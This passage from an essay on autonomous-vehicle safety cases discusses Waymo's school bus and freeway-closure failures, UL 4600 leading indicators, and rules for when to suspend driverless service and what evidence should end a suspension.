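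Waymo's comparison covers only crashes on surface streets, so the freeway incursions cannot affect the published averages. A car that enters a closure and drives past road workers without hitting them counts the same as one that never entered. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

### Warning signs before a crash

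Crashes are a *lagging* indicator because they reveal a problem only after it has done harm. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 can serve as *leading* indicators, which give earlier warning. Each one attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a company's cars meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week in one city, and the company claims that they fail to wait at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the claim were true, there would be at most 0.8 failures on average in four weeks. At Austin's rate there would be six, so the company would know within a month that something was wrong, while its injury statistics might not show the problem for years.

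As with the recordings of pedestrian crossings, the measurement must not depend on the ability it is meant to check. A company can search its logs for every time a car moved while a school bus's stop arm was out, because the cars detected the buses. But a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will record an ordinary drive, so to count those failures the company needs information from outside the car, such as road agencies' closure schedules, police reports and passengers' complaints.

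Indicators can also test a safety case's assumptions. A company that relies on remote assistants could track how long cars wait for an answer and set a threshold well below the delays that stranded Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

A safety indicator helps only if someone is required to act on it. American regulators learned of the school bus incidents from a news report and a school district's letter. The new UN rules, by contrast, require manufacturers to report safety-related events. A similar duty in the United States would have to cover serious traffic violations as well as crashes.

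### When to take cars off the road

Withdrawing a whole fleet over one fault could do more harm than good. Waymo's estimate implies about 13 more injury crashes a week if people drove its cars' miles instead. It usually makes more sense to withdraw the cars only from the conditions in which the safety case has failed, as California did by banning them from freeways but not from other roads.

Even a narrow restriction can lead to more injuries. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had fixed the problem, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Over five days, those hours add up to about a quarter of the week. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 400,000 miles a week in Austin and had 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million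 miles than its benchmark. If its driving were spread evenly over the week and people drove the missing miles, the restriction would cause about one extra injury crash and prevent about six illegal passes of school buses every four weeks. Somebody who compared only expected injuries might keep the cars running during those hours, while somebody who applied the careful-driver standard would stop them. Keeping the cars away from school bus routes at those times might satisfy both.

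A developer can avoid arguing about this during a crisis by writing the triggers for suspension into its safety case before release. For example, it could suspend a function after any failure that puts people on foot in the path of a fast-moving car, or after the second failure of a kind it claimed to have fixed. Under either rule, the closure near Burlingame would have required Waymo to end its freeway rides six days before the DMV ended them.

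The safety case should also state what evidence will end a suspension. There were more than a dozen incursions in April and May, or about 1.5 a week. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a repair had made them ten times rarer, Waymo would have to drive as much on the same freeways for about 20 weeks without an incursion. A specialist behind the wheel would reduce the risk to road workers during this test, but Waymo would have to count every closure the car would have entered had the specialist not intervened. Staging closures on a test track would be quicker, but they would have to include the layouts of cones, signs and lights that the cars had misread.
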